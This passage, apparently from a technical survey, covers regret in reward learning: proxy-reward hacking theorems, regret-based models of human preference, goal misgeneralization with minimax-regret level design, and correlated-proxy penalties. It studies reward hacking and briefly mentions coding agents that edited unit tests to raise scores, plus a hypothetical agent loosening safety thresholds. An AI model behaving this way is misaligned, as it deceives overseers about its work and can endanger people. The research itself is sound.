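Low regret is the most demanding standard. Regret smaller than the best policy's lead over both the reference policy and the threshold rules out the other failures. But a robot that beats a poor reference policy may still miss most of the reward it could have earned, and one that avoids catastrophe may be worse than the policy it replaced. Marklund and colleagues also average over possible environments and true rewards, so an acceptable average can include some terrible cases.

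Other results use different standards of comparison. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare the final state with any chosen level of utility, and Karwowski and colleagues compare the end of training with its best point. Skalse and colleagues define unhackable pairs by how the two reward functions rank every two policies, without a standard of this kind.

### From worst cases to ordinary systems

Several of these theorems show that a bad proxy exists without showing that anyone is likely to write or learn it. Cross and colleagues give an extreme example. For any continuous measure of human value, any tolerance, however small, and any probability short of certainty, they show that some proxy stays within that tolerance of the measure with that probability, yet gives its highest score to the worst possible state. They build this proxy by copying the true values and adding a very thin spike at that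 state.

They concede that this proxy is unnatural and that they would need a probability distribution over proxies to say how often anything like it occurs. Their agent also has unlimited optimising power, whereas a training method that improves behaviour in small steps receives no signal from a spike it never reaches. The example is more worrying for systems that search widely or become much more capable after their designers have tested the proxy. The number of situations also matters. In one of their examples, a railway agent controls two switches and agrees with its designers about three of the four settings, but prefers the fourth, which makes the trains collide. A test can check all four settings, but each added switch doubles the number to check.

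Skalse and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues found reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings with hand-made proxies. Pan and colleagues were looking for failures, whereas Karwowski and colleagues drew their rewards at random and found a late fall in true reward in about a fifth of their runs. Neither figure is an estimate of the risk for a proxy that designers have tested and corrected. Marklund and colleagues note that most documented reward hacking has been benign, although they also mention recent reports of coding agents that modified unit tests to improve their scores.

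Imperfect proxies can also be useful. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* considers fields like medicine and law, where expert judgements are scarce but cheaper proxy judgements are plentiful. It gives sufficient conditions for the proxy data to reduce the number of expert judgements needed.

Many deployed systems also differ from the agents in these theorems because their developers train them for a limited time and then freeze their parameters. A frozen system no longer explicitly optimises the proxy, but it may still behave as if it were pursuing some objective. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a system is safe. Their theorems also exclude designers who keep correcting the proxy while the agent works. For example, an energy company's coding agent might reduce recorded outages by loosening the safety thresholds. The company could penalise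 that change if it noticed it before a blackout.

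## Regret as an account of what people prefer (2022 onward)

Learning a reward model from people's comparisons requires an assumption about how rewards lead to choices. Most methods, including CRED, assume that people add up the rewards in each stretch of behaviour and tend to pick the larger total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that people instead compare how far each stretch departs from the best possible behaviour.

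Regret here applies to actions, which the person judges by a single reward function. The learner doesn't have access to that function, so it calculates the regret of every segment of behavior under each candidate reward and keeps the candidate that makes the person's choices most probable.

### Two ways to score a stretch of behaviour

A segment is a short run of states and actions. Both accounts use the same probability formula as CRED, so a larger gap between two scores makes the choice more certain. They differ in how they score a segment. The usual score is the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards in the segment. Knox and colleagues use minus the regret. When every action has a predictable result and there is no discounting,

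regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards in the segment + V*(end)]

where V*(*s*) is the best return still achievable from state *s*.

In one example, a robot on a grid loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. It starts four steps away, so V*(start) is −4. If it takes two steps towards the goal, it loses 2 points and has two steps left, for a regret of −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. If it takes two steps away, it also loses 2 points but has six steps left, for a regret of −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that people choose each equally often. The regret model predicts that they choose the first segment 98% of the time.

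The two scores can also rank a pair of segments in opposite order. In one segment, a car speeds towards a wall, but the segment ends before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a crash but scrapes its side. The first segment has the higher partial return because it leaves out the crash, but the second has the lower regret.

When results are partly random, the formula above would penalise bad luck. Knox and colleagues therefore replace each actual result with its average:

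regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

Here Q*(*s*, *a*) is the best expected return after taking action *a* in state *s*. The difference Q*(*s*, *a*) − V*(*s*) is the optimal advantage, A*(*s*, *a*), which is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. Under this definition, buying a lottery ticket has positive regret even if the ticket wins. A person who judges by results would disagree, and Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

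### What choices could reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited data on choices based on regret is enough to identify the optimal policies. The data must include every pair of segments of some fixed length, and the person must choose the segment with less regret more than half the time. Any reward function that fits the choices perfectly then has the same optimal policies as the true one. The proof relies on regret never being negative. The segments the person ranks highest are therefore exactly those made up of optimal actions, so they show which actions are optimal in each state. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the learned reward function ranks the other policies correctly.

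Partial return lacks this guarantee in three situations, one of which is when people never make mistakes. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0 and a risky one either loses 10 or wins some prize, with equal probability. Someone who always picks the larger sum ranks winning first, the safe action second and losing last. This ranking is the same for a prize of 9 as for a prize of 11, although the risky action is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. Random mistakes help because people make fewer of them when the difference between the sums is large.

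The second problem arises in tasks that can end at different times. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the best policy in these tasks, but it changes the partial returns of two equally long segments by the same amount, so the constant cannot be inferred from choices between them. The third problem arises when each segment has only one step. The discount factor can change which policy is best, but it has no effect on a one-step sum, so it cannot be inferred from the choices either.

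### The delivery study

Knox and colleagues used a driving game to test whether people choose by regret. A van on a 10 × 10 grid earns 50 points at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. Either event ends the trip. Each move costs 1 point, or 2 on brick. Some squares hold a coin, which adds 1 point, or a roadblock, which subtracts 1. The participants learned these rewards as sums of money and practised driving. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most three moves long.

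Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people online, then excluded 58 who did badly on a comprehension test and 35 who at some point preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 provided 1,812 choices.

| Model of choice | Prediction error (cross-entropy) | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
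| Regret with adjustable weights | 0.55 | 58% |

Regret predicts better than partial return, but neither predicts individual choices well. In the last row, the weight of each part of the regret formula is fitted to the data. With the weight of the sum of rewards set to 1, the value of the end state had a weight of 0.94, close to the 1 that regret requires. The value of the start state had a weight of −0.53 instead of −1. People seem to have cared about where a segment led, but to have allowed only about half as much as regret requires for where it began.

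Knox and colleagues next compared the policies that result from each model. They used each model to learn a reward function from the choices, found the best policy for it and scored that policy under the true reward. Both models always led to nearly optimal driving with about 180 choices or more, but the regret model did so more often with roughly 20 to 90. When they tried the learned rewards on 100 other maps, they found no statistically significant difference between the models.

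The main comparison gave partial return an advantage, because Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs specifically to help it, including segments in which the trip ends before the last move. Without those segments, the partial-return policy scored −12.7 and the regret policy scored 0.999, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. This is the problem with constants again, since the remaining data contained little evidence of whether an extra move is good or bad.

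In simulations on 100 random maps, the regret and partial return models were each fitted to choices generated with the same model. With 30 choices, the regret model led to nearly optimal policies on 83 maps, and the partial return model did so on 73. With 3,000 choices, the regret model did so on 96 maps and the partial return model on 91. Both did worse when fitted to choices generated with the other model, and the regret model fitted to partial return choices did worst.

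Regret also takes more computation, because V* changes with every candidate reward. Knox and colleagues approximated V* from 70 policies prepared in advance, using stored feature totals for each policy (successor features, which Barreto and colleagues introduced). They expect this approximation to be harder in complex tasks.

### When an advantage passes for a reward

If people choose by regret, most reward models rest on a wrong assumption, yet they often work. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. A method that assumes partial return fits a function whose sum over each segment explains the choices. If the choices follow regret, that function is the optimal advantage, which is then used as if it were the reward.

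With an exact advantage function, the mistake is harmless. In the grid, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, bumping into a wall −1 and a step away −2. The best possible total is therefore 0, and the agent gets it by taking the best action in every state. The optimal policies stay the same whatever the discount factor. The advantage is the original reward after potential shaping with V* as the potential. Learning is also faster, because the agent can tell immediately whether an action was good.

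A learned advantage function is only approximate, and comparisons between equally long segments cannot determine a constant added to all its values. Suppose the learned values are all 1.5 too high, so that a step towards the goal earns 1.5, a bump 0.5 and a step away −0.5. An agent that treats these values as rewards can earn an unlimited total by bumping into a wall forever, so it never goes to the goal. In general, an undiscounted agent avoids ending the task if some loop has a positive total, and ends it if every loop has a negative total. Ending the task is harmful when the best policy is to continue indefinitely.

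An agent can avoid the problem by using the learned function directly and always taking the action with the highest learned advantage, since adding a constant doesn't change which action that is. Knox and colleagues compared this with treating the function as a reward in 1,080 runs on small grids, with simulated choices. The results differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the loops predicted which method would do better. Including segments that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of zero, also helps by bringing the best value in each state closer to 0, though not all the way.

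The advantage is safe because it subtracts the value of the state the agent leaves. Participants in the delivery study gave the start state only about half its proper weight, so a function learned from choices like theirs might partly mix reward with value, the conflation that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe.

Knox and colleagues also apply their explanation to language models such as ChatGPT. The developers collected comparisons of single responses and trained the model to maximise the score of each response, ignoring the rest of the conversation. Ignoring the rest is hard to justify if the score is a reward. If the score is an optimal advantage, it already includes the later effects of the response, so choosing the response with the highest score is correct. The training code is the same under both interpretations, but a developer who wants a reward function for whole conversations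 would need a different method under each. The advantage interpretation assumes that the people comparing responses can foresee how a conversation would go.

### When people are wrong about the environment

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice between Partial Trajectories*, object that regret depends on what people believe as well as what they want. In their example, a robot near the left edge of a grid has to reach a treasure on the right. Given one segment that goes left and another that goes right, someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, prefers the one that goes left.

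Suppose this belief is false. A robot that knows the real grid and assumes the person does too concludes that going left is the best action. Only a large reward at the left edge could explain this, so the robot goes there and keeps pushing against the wall.

Marklund and Van Roy propose a different score, the bootstrapped return:

score = sum of rewards in the segment + V(end)

Here V is the person's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. The learner infers both *r* and V from the choices. In the example, the false belief shows up as a high V at the left edge, and the robot can discard V and plan with *r* and its own map. The learner can separate *r* from V because two segments that end in the same state have the same V, so a choice between them depends only on the rewards.

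Their theorem assumes that some reward function expresses the person's preferences about endless futures. It also assumes that the person prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine coming after it, and that this imagined future settles into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts. Under these assumptions, some pair of *r* and V explains the choices, and in every such pair *r* expresses what the person wants.

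They tested this on a 5 × 5 grid with two simulated people who both wanted the robot in the top right corner. One of them believed the robot could pass through the outer walls. The method recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger values of V slowed learning, and comparing segments that end in the same state sped it up.

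The next table gives Marklund and Van Roy's results on whether unlimited data guarantees a reward that matches the person's preferences. For the case where people choose by regret, they assume that the agent knows how the environment works.

| How people choose | Fitted as partial return | Fitted as regret | Fitted as bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with true beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
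| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped model is the most robust of the three, but it does not solve the problem for people who choose by regret. It can fit their choices perfectly by setting V to zero and treating the advantage, calculated with the false map, as the reward, so the robot still pushes against the wall.

Determining which row applies requires data on human choices, and Marklund and Van Roy collected none. In the delivery study, the weight of −0.53 on the start state is about halfway between −1, the weight under regret, and 0, the weight under bootstrapped return. Knox and colleagues also tried a version of bootstrapped return that uses the true V*, and the regret model led to policies at least as good. However, they had taught participants how the game worked and excluded those who did not understand it, so the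 study provides little evidence about people with false beliefs.

### Regret in language-model training

In a language model, the state is the text so far and an action adds the next piece. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, adapt regret to this setting in a method called RePO. It extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. DPO scores an output *o* after the text *q* by

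α log [π(o | q) / π_ref(o | q)]

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before this training, and α sets the penalty for moving away from it. For the policy that is optimal under this penalty, the score equals Q* − V*, which is again an optimal advantage.

RePO also takes account of who wrote the text. If μ is the policy that produced it, the regret is

V*(q) − Q^μ(q, o) = −α log [π*(o | q) / π_ref(o | q)] + α D

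where Q^μ is the expected return if μ continues after *o*, and D measures how far μ's later choices are likely to depart from those of the optimal policy π*. Suppose two models write the same correct first step of a proof, but one of them usually makes a mistake later. The score in DPO is the same for both. In RePO the weaker model's step has more regret, on the theory that people judge unfinished work by imagining how its author would finish it.

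This regret is the same for every reward function that makes π* optimal, because with the penalty in place, such rewards differ only by potential shaping, which cancels in the regret. Shaping does change the sum of the rewards in an unfinished answer, so a method that uses partial return has to fix the shaping some other way. The scale of the reward is fixed for a given α, because multiplying the reward by 10 without changing α would change the optimal policy.

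Calculating D exactly would require sampling many continuations from every point in the text. Kim and colleagues instead use the rest of the actual answer as a single sample. If they don't know μ, they assume the answer's author was certain to write it.

They trained models on about 16,000 synthetic preference pairs and, separately, on 69,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, so the experiments test RePO as a training method, not as a theory of human choice. KTO, a rival method, learns from single answers labeled good or bad. The following percentages are some of the results for a model with 4 billion parameters.

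| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (win rate, adjusted for length) | Arena-Hard (win rate) | GSM8K (maths) | MATH (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 32.9 | 44.5 | 87.9 | 56.7 |
| KTO | 52.3 | 63.9 | 90.8 | 67.4 |
| RePO | 55.1 | 60.1 | 90.6 | 65.5 |

RePO beats DPO on all four but loses to KTO on three. Its lead over DPO in mathematics is uncertain because Kim and colleagues report a higher DPO score on MATH in a later experiment with the same model, 63.7% instead of 56.7%. The higher score would reduce the lead from 8.9 points to 1.8.

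That later experiment tested whether RePO already favours complete solutions. Kim and colleagues removed the last 16 to 80 tokens (short pieces of text), including the answer, from correct solutions, and added 30,000 pairs in which the full solution counted as better than the shortened one. The extra pairs raised DPO's score on GSM8K from 85.2% to 88.6% but raised RePO's only from 90.6% to 91.0%. With a smaller model, they raised DPO's score by 5.2 points and lowered RePO's by 0.2.

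## Choosing training environments by regret to expose a wrong goal (2020 onward)

Training on a reward function that expresses exactly what its designers want can still produce a policy that pursues something else. Suppose the parcel robot trains on reward B, which subtracts 3 points for each broken vase, but almost none of its training houses contain vases. In a house without vases, Fast is the best policy under both A and B, so the robot can earn nearly the maximum under B by behaving as if its reward were A. This behavior becomes a problem only in a house with vases, where Fast has a regret of 6 under B.

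Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent avoids obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

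Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish goal misgeneralization from an ordinary loss of ability. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. The agent got stuck when they turned its view upside down. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot skilfully and kept losing points, although it could observe the losses. Doing nothing would usually have earned 0 or 1, so the agent's skill made the result worse. For behaviour to count as goal misgeneralization under their definition, it must fit some unintended goal, and the agent must still be able to learn the intended task quickly in the new situation. The agent doesn't need an internal representation of a goal.

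It is hard to predict which wrong goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape tended to matter more than colour for 108 agents they trained to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Goals from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal. The agents' choices were still fairly consistent. For about 90% of the pairs of objects they had held back, Brown and Young could use one score per object to predict which one an agent would choose more often.

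### Why the hardest environments are the wrong ones

More varied training can help. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But the designer has to know that the coin's position needs to vary, and in a complicated environment there may be thousands of such features.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proposed leaving this choice to an algorithm. The designer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls and the goal in a maze. Each setting of the parameters is a level, and the algorithm selects which levels the agent trains on. The standard alternative, domain randomisation, draws levels at random.

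Dennis and colleagues' adversary picks the levels where the agent has the most regret. An adversary that instead picked the levels where the agent earns least could simply wall off the goal, which guarantees a low return but teaches the agent nothing. For example, a mouse that has to find cheese in a maze but has learned to run to the top-left corner has high regret in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else it could reach.

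| Maze | Mouse's return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cheese somewhere else | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cheese behind walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mouse's return is equally low in the last two mazes, but its regret is above zero only in the middle one. The adversary can find that maze without knowing that the mouse prefers corners, because regret depends only on the true reward and the mouse's behaviour. The criterion is Savage's minimax regret, with levels in place of states of the world.

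Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates the best possible return by training a second agent, the antagonist, in the same levels. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return over several attempts minus the main agent's average return. The adversary and the antagonist receive this difference as their reward, and the main agent receives its negative. If quick solutions earn more, the difference is largest in the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the main agent can't, so the levels gradually become harder as the main agent improves.

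Dennis and colleagues proved that if this contest reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly play their best response, the main agent has a minimax-regret policy. Such training doesn't always converge, but in a hand-designed labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against the return-minimising adversary and 0% for agents trained on random levels. These tests measured how well the agents navigated, not whether they had learned the right goal.

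### Two theorems about imperfect training

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to wrong goals. They compare the true goal with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is *C*-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than *C* short of the best true return. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels. The setup assumes that returns run from 0 to 1 and that training is imperfect, ending with some policy that scores within ε of the best value of the training objective.

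Ordinary training maximises expected return over the training levels. They prove that if α ≤ ε, some policy meets this standard but still pursues the proxy in deployment, where it loses more than β*C*. An example is a mouse that pursues the proxy everywhere when α = 0.5% and ε = 1%.

- In the 99.5% of training levels that are non-distinguishing, it loses nothing.
- In the other 0.5%, it loses at most 1, the whole range of returns.
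- Its average loss is therefore at most 0.005 × 1 = 0.005, which is within the permitted 0.01.

If every level in deployment is distinguishing and *C* is 0.9, the same mouse loses more than 0.9 there.

The theorem shows only that ordinary training can produce this mouse. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, studied how training selects between policies. They taught a small language model to answer as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. The questions differed only in their labels. Alice answered those labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% and reduced accuracy on those labelled B from 40% to zero. The researchers built this failure deliberately, so it doesn't show how often such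 failures arise naturally. They also proved, for a simplified model, that when several policies tie for the highest training reward, training increases the lead of whichever was most common at the start. If corner-seeking and cheese-seeking tied in this way, an early lead for corner-seeking would grow.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' other theorem replaces average return with minimax expected regret, which scores a policy by its expected regret on the mix of levels that is worst for it. Its proof also takes only a few steps.

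- The policy can see the whole level, so a single policy could act optimally in every one. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0.
- With ε = 1%, training ends with a policy whose worst-case regret is at most 0.01.
- The adversary could have chosen the mix of levels that occurs in deployment, so the policy loses at most 0.01 there too.

This excludes the corner-seeking mouse, whose regret is above 0.9 in the distinguishing levels, and the argument does not depend on the share α. Under average return, the 99.5% of levels that are harmless dilute the mouse's loss, but a regret-maximising adversary can leave them out. A proxy with regret below 0.01 in deployment would still not be excluded.

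The comparison is uneven because the same ε is a much stricter requirement under minimax regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show that a policy meets this requirement if and only if it is within ε of the best return on every possible mix of levels. The guarantee therefore nearly restates what the training has to achieve, and the practical question is whether any method achieves it. A weaker adversary also weakens the guarantee. If the adversary can miss the maximum regret by up to 0.05, the limit on the loss rises by the same amount, from 0.01 to 0.06.

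The guarantee also weakens when the policy can't see which level it is in. Suppose the parcel robot is trained on B but cannot tell whether a house contains vases. Its minimax-regret policy is then the same blend of Fast and Careful as when the vase penalty was unknown, with a regret of 2 in either kind of house. If the robot works only in houses with vases, Careful would have no regret, but minimax training does not favor it over the blend. Beukman, Coward and colleagues found in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) that learning can stall in this situation, because the adversary keeps choosing levels where regret cannot fall further. Their refined objective keeps the limit on worst-case regret while continuing to improve the policy in other levels.

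### Three maze tasks

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas with a simulated mouse in mazes of 13 × 13 squares. The mouse always trained on the true reward. In the third task, opening a chest uses up a key.

| Task | True reward | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 for the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese placed at random |
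| Cheese on a dish | 1 for the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and chests | 1 for each chest opened | Collect keys as well as opening chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

This classification is approximate because walls sometimes make the cheese unreachable. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the trained mice on 256 distinguishing levels.

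The experiments compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods. Prioritised level replay samples random levels, stores the 4,096 with the highest estimated regret and trains the mouse only on those. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the changed levels with high regret. In the main experiments, these changes could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce many variants of a distinguishing level once ACCEL had found it.

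Both methods estimate regret as the best return for a level minus the mouse's current average return there. In one version of the experiment, a program calculated the best return exactly. It found the shortest path for the cheese tasks and checked 21,600 orders of collection for keys and chests. The other version used the highest return achieved on the level so far, which is closer to what one could do in a realistic task.

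Domain randomisation led to the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were distinguishing in the corner and keys tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. The mice that failed still did well on non-distinguishing levels and went efficiently to the corner or the dish on the others, so they had kept their abilities. In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. It couldn't do so when the share was zero, but a version that could move the cheese freely when changing levels succeeded even then.

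These successes are averages over many levels. When the researchers moved the cheese to each of 122 positions in one maze, some mice regularly failed to get it at certain positions. The regret-based methods also need extra runs to assess levels, so training on the cheese tasks took about 80 minutes instead of 40.

More training only partly substitutes for choosing levels by regret. When 0.1% of levels in the dish task were distinguishing levels, domain randomisation gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps, as expected if longer training reduces ε. At lower shares, it still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did within 200 million.

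The 1% threshold in the dish task also depends on what the mouse sees. Its input contained six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's, which made the dish easier to learn. With one copy of each, every method was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding copies of the dish's position made domain randomisation much worse but hardly affected the regret-based methods.

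The researchers also tried adversaries that select levels for low return instead of high regret. In the corner task, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable under most settings, compared with about 18% of ordinary non-distinguishing levels. Mice trained this way did badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

None of these tasks can show how harmful a wrong goal might be. The mouse's reward never falls below 0, so the mouse scores no lower by running to the wrong place than by standing still. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues more generally that comparing an agent with the best possible policy cannot distinguish a disappointing result from a catastrophic one.

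### When the estimate hides the wrong goal

In the keys-and-chests task, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it had to estimate the best possible return from past attempts. Suppose a level has 10 keys and 3 chests, and the mouse spends so long collecting keys that it opens only one chest on each attempt. Ignoring discounting, its regret is 2. But the highest return so far is 1, so the estimated regret is 0 and ACCEL discards the level. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, chests are easy to come across, and the mouse might open 3 on a lucky attempt when its average is 2. The estimated regret is then 1, so ACCEL keeps the level and fills its store with variants of it, which may be why ACCEL did even worse than prioritised level replay.

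The problem also arises in other tasks. *TRACED* (2025) points out that the best policy is unknown in complex environments, so all practical methods use a substitute for regret. PAIRED compares the agent's return with that of a second agent, but the second agent might learn the same wrong goal. The difference between their returns would then be close to zero in the levels that would expose that goal.

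*No Regrets* (2024) attributes the weak results of earlier methods to poor regret estimates. In a simulated navigation task, choosing levels by the agent's failure rate worked well when every level was solvable but badly otherwise, because unsolvable levels have the highest failure rate. The paper's method chooses levels by the success rate multiplied by the failure rate, which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. It produced more robust navigation than the existing methods, but it could miss a wrong goal. A level where the mouse always runs to the corner and never gets the cheese has a success rate of 0, so it scores 0, the same as an unsolvable level.

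*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) estimates regret from the agent's own predictions of its return, which doesn't require a successful attempt. A level scores highly if the agent predicts a high return at some point in a run and then doesn't receive it. This might detect a mouse that predicts a reward in the corner and finds nothing there. However, predictions can also be too optimistic in unsolvable levels, so Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. That rule would also give zero to every level in which the mouse has always pursued the wrong goal. Distinguishing these levels from unsolvable ones requires information from outside the agent's own attempts, such as the shortest-path calculation in the maze experiments.

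### What the guarantee assumes about rare levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the true reward is reliable in distinguishing levels, however rare those levels are. The adversary chooses the reward in Regan and Boutilier's planning problem, but here it can change only the environment. If the parcel robot's owner forgot about vases and wrote reward A, Fast has zero measured regret in every house, so no choice of houses can reveal the mistake.

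A reward error in a rare level can do more damage here than in ordinary training. Suppose a fault in the program gives 50 points for touching a particular wall. An agent that doesn't touch the wall has high measured regret there, so the adversary would keep choosing that level until the agent learned to exploit the fault. Designers are most likely to make such mistakes in situations they didn't have in mind, as with the forgotten lava in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example.

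The other assumption is that the training system can produce distinguishing levels. The theorem covers any mix of deployment levels that were available to the adversary. If the simulator contains no vases, the adversary cannot add them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that such cases may need other methods, such as letting the agent ask an expert in unfamiliar situations. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that keeps learning in the new environment without reward information there.

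Generators that produce more kinds of levels would help with this, but each new kind also needs a reliable reward. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) includes PAIRED among the ways to build training environments for language models. It also covers ZeroGUI, which creates tasks from what is on a computer's screen and uses a vision-language model to estimate the reward from screenshots. If those estimates are wrong in unusual tasks, an adversary that searches for high regret may select those tasks.

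## Training against a set of plausible true rewards (2024 onward)

Recent methods train neural networks against an adversary that chooses the reward, as in Regan and Boutilier's planning problem. They usually start with a proxy reward and an assumption about how wrong it can be, without any answers from a user.

### Proxies that work on ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers usually picture ordinary behaviour and write a reward that fits it. In the traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a sensible proxy as long as cars drive roughly as people do, because higher speeds then go with shorter journeys. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore count a reward function as a proxy if it has a positive correlation with the true reward *R* over the state-action pairs that a reference policy visits:

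r = E₀[ (proxy − mean of proxy) / (s.d. of proxy) × (R − mean of R) / (s.d. of R) ]

Here E₀ is the average over the reference policy's visits, and the means and standard deviations are computed over the same visits. The symbol *r* is the correlation, not a reward.

A proxy in this sense can differ from the true reward by any amount in states the reference policy rarely visits. The definition excludes the negative of the true reward, which would also produce bad behaviour but which nobody would choose as a proxy. Reward hacking still means earning less true reward than the reference policy does. Suppose the parcel robot's older routine avoids most vases. Deliveries then account for most of the variation in reward B during its shifts, so reward A is a correlated proxy for B. Optimising A still leads to reward hacking, because Fast earns less under B than the routine does.

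To prevent this, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty from the proxy return, so that the agent maximises

proxy return − λ √χ²

χ² = Σ f₀ (f/f₀ − 1)²

where *f* and *f*₀ are the visitation frequencies of the trained policy and the reference policy, rescaled to add up to 1. Returns are then averages per step.

Developers of language models usually penalise the KL divergence between the trained and reference policies' action probabilities, which is the average logarithm of their ratio. This penalty can miss a large change in behaviour that would show up in visitation frequencies. For example, a robot may take one unusual turn into a room full of vases and spend the rest of its shift there, even if it otherwise chooses its actions exactly as the reference policy would.

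The choice of χ² over KL divergence also matters. Suppose the reference policy spends one step in a million in a state where the true reward is −1,000, and the reward is 0 everywhere else. Under the reference policy, this reward has a standard deviation of 1. A new policy that spends 1% of its steps in the bad state loses 10 points per step on average. The KL divergence between the two policies' state frequencies is only 0.08, but χ² is about 100, and its square root, 10, matches the loss. In general, √χ² is the largest change in average reward that any reward function with a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy can produce.

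In experiments on traffic, pandemic policy, insulin doses and a language model, Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalising visitation frequencies produced more true reward than penalising action probabilities. The χ² penalty also tended to be less sensitive to λ than a KL penalty.

### The worst reward with a given correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, asked how much a policy is sure to earn if the designer knows only the correlation. Their set contains every reward function that has correlation *r* with the proxy, mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the reference policy's visits. Fixing the mean and standard deviation gives all the rewards the same zero point and scale, which maximin requires. The reference policy then earns 0 under every reward in the set, so a policy's worst return is its smallest possible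 improvement over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations.

Liu and colleagues find the worst reward with Lagrange multipliers, but it can also be found geometrically. Let *p* be the proxy rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, *L* the ratio *f*/*f*₀, and *m* the policy's return under *p*.

1. Any reward in the set has the form R = r p + √(1 − r²) q, where *q* also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and has no correlation with *p*.
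2. The policy's return under *R* is the average of (L − 1)R over the reference policy's visits.
3. The average of (L − 1)p is *m*.
4. The part of L − 1 that has no correlation with *p* has size √(χ² − m²), so the average of (L − 1)q can be as low as −√(χ² − m²).

The worst return is therefore

r m − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − m²)

The max-min method trains the policy to maximize its smallest improvement over the reference policy across the rewards in the set. If the true reward is in the set, the policy improves on the reference policy by at least that amount.

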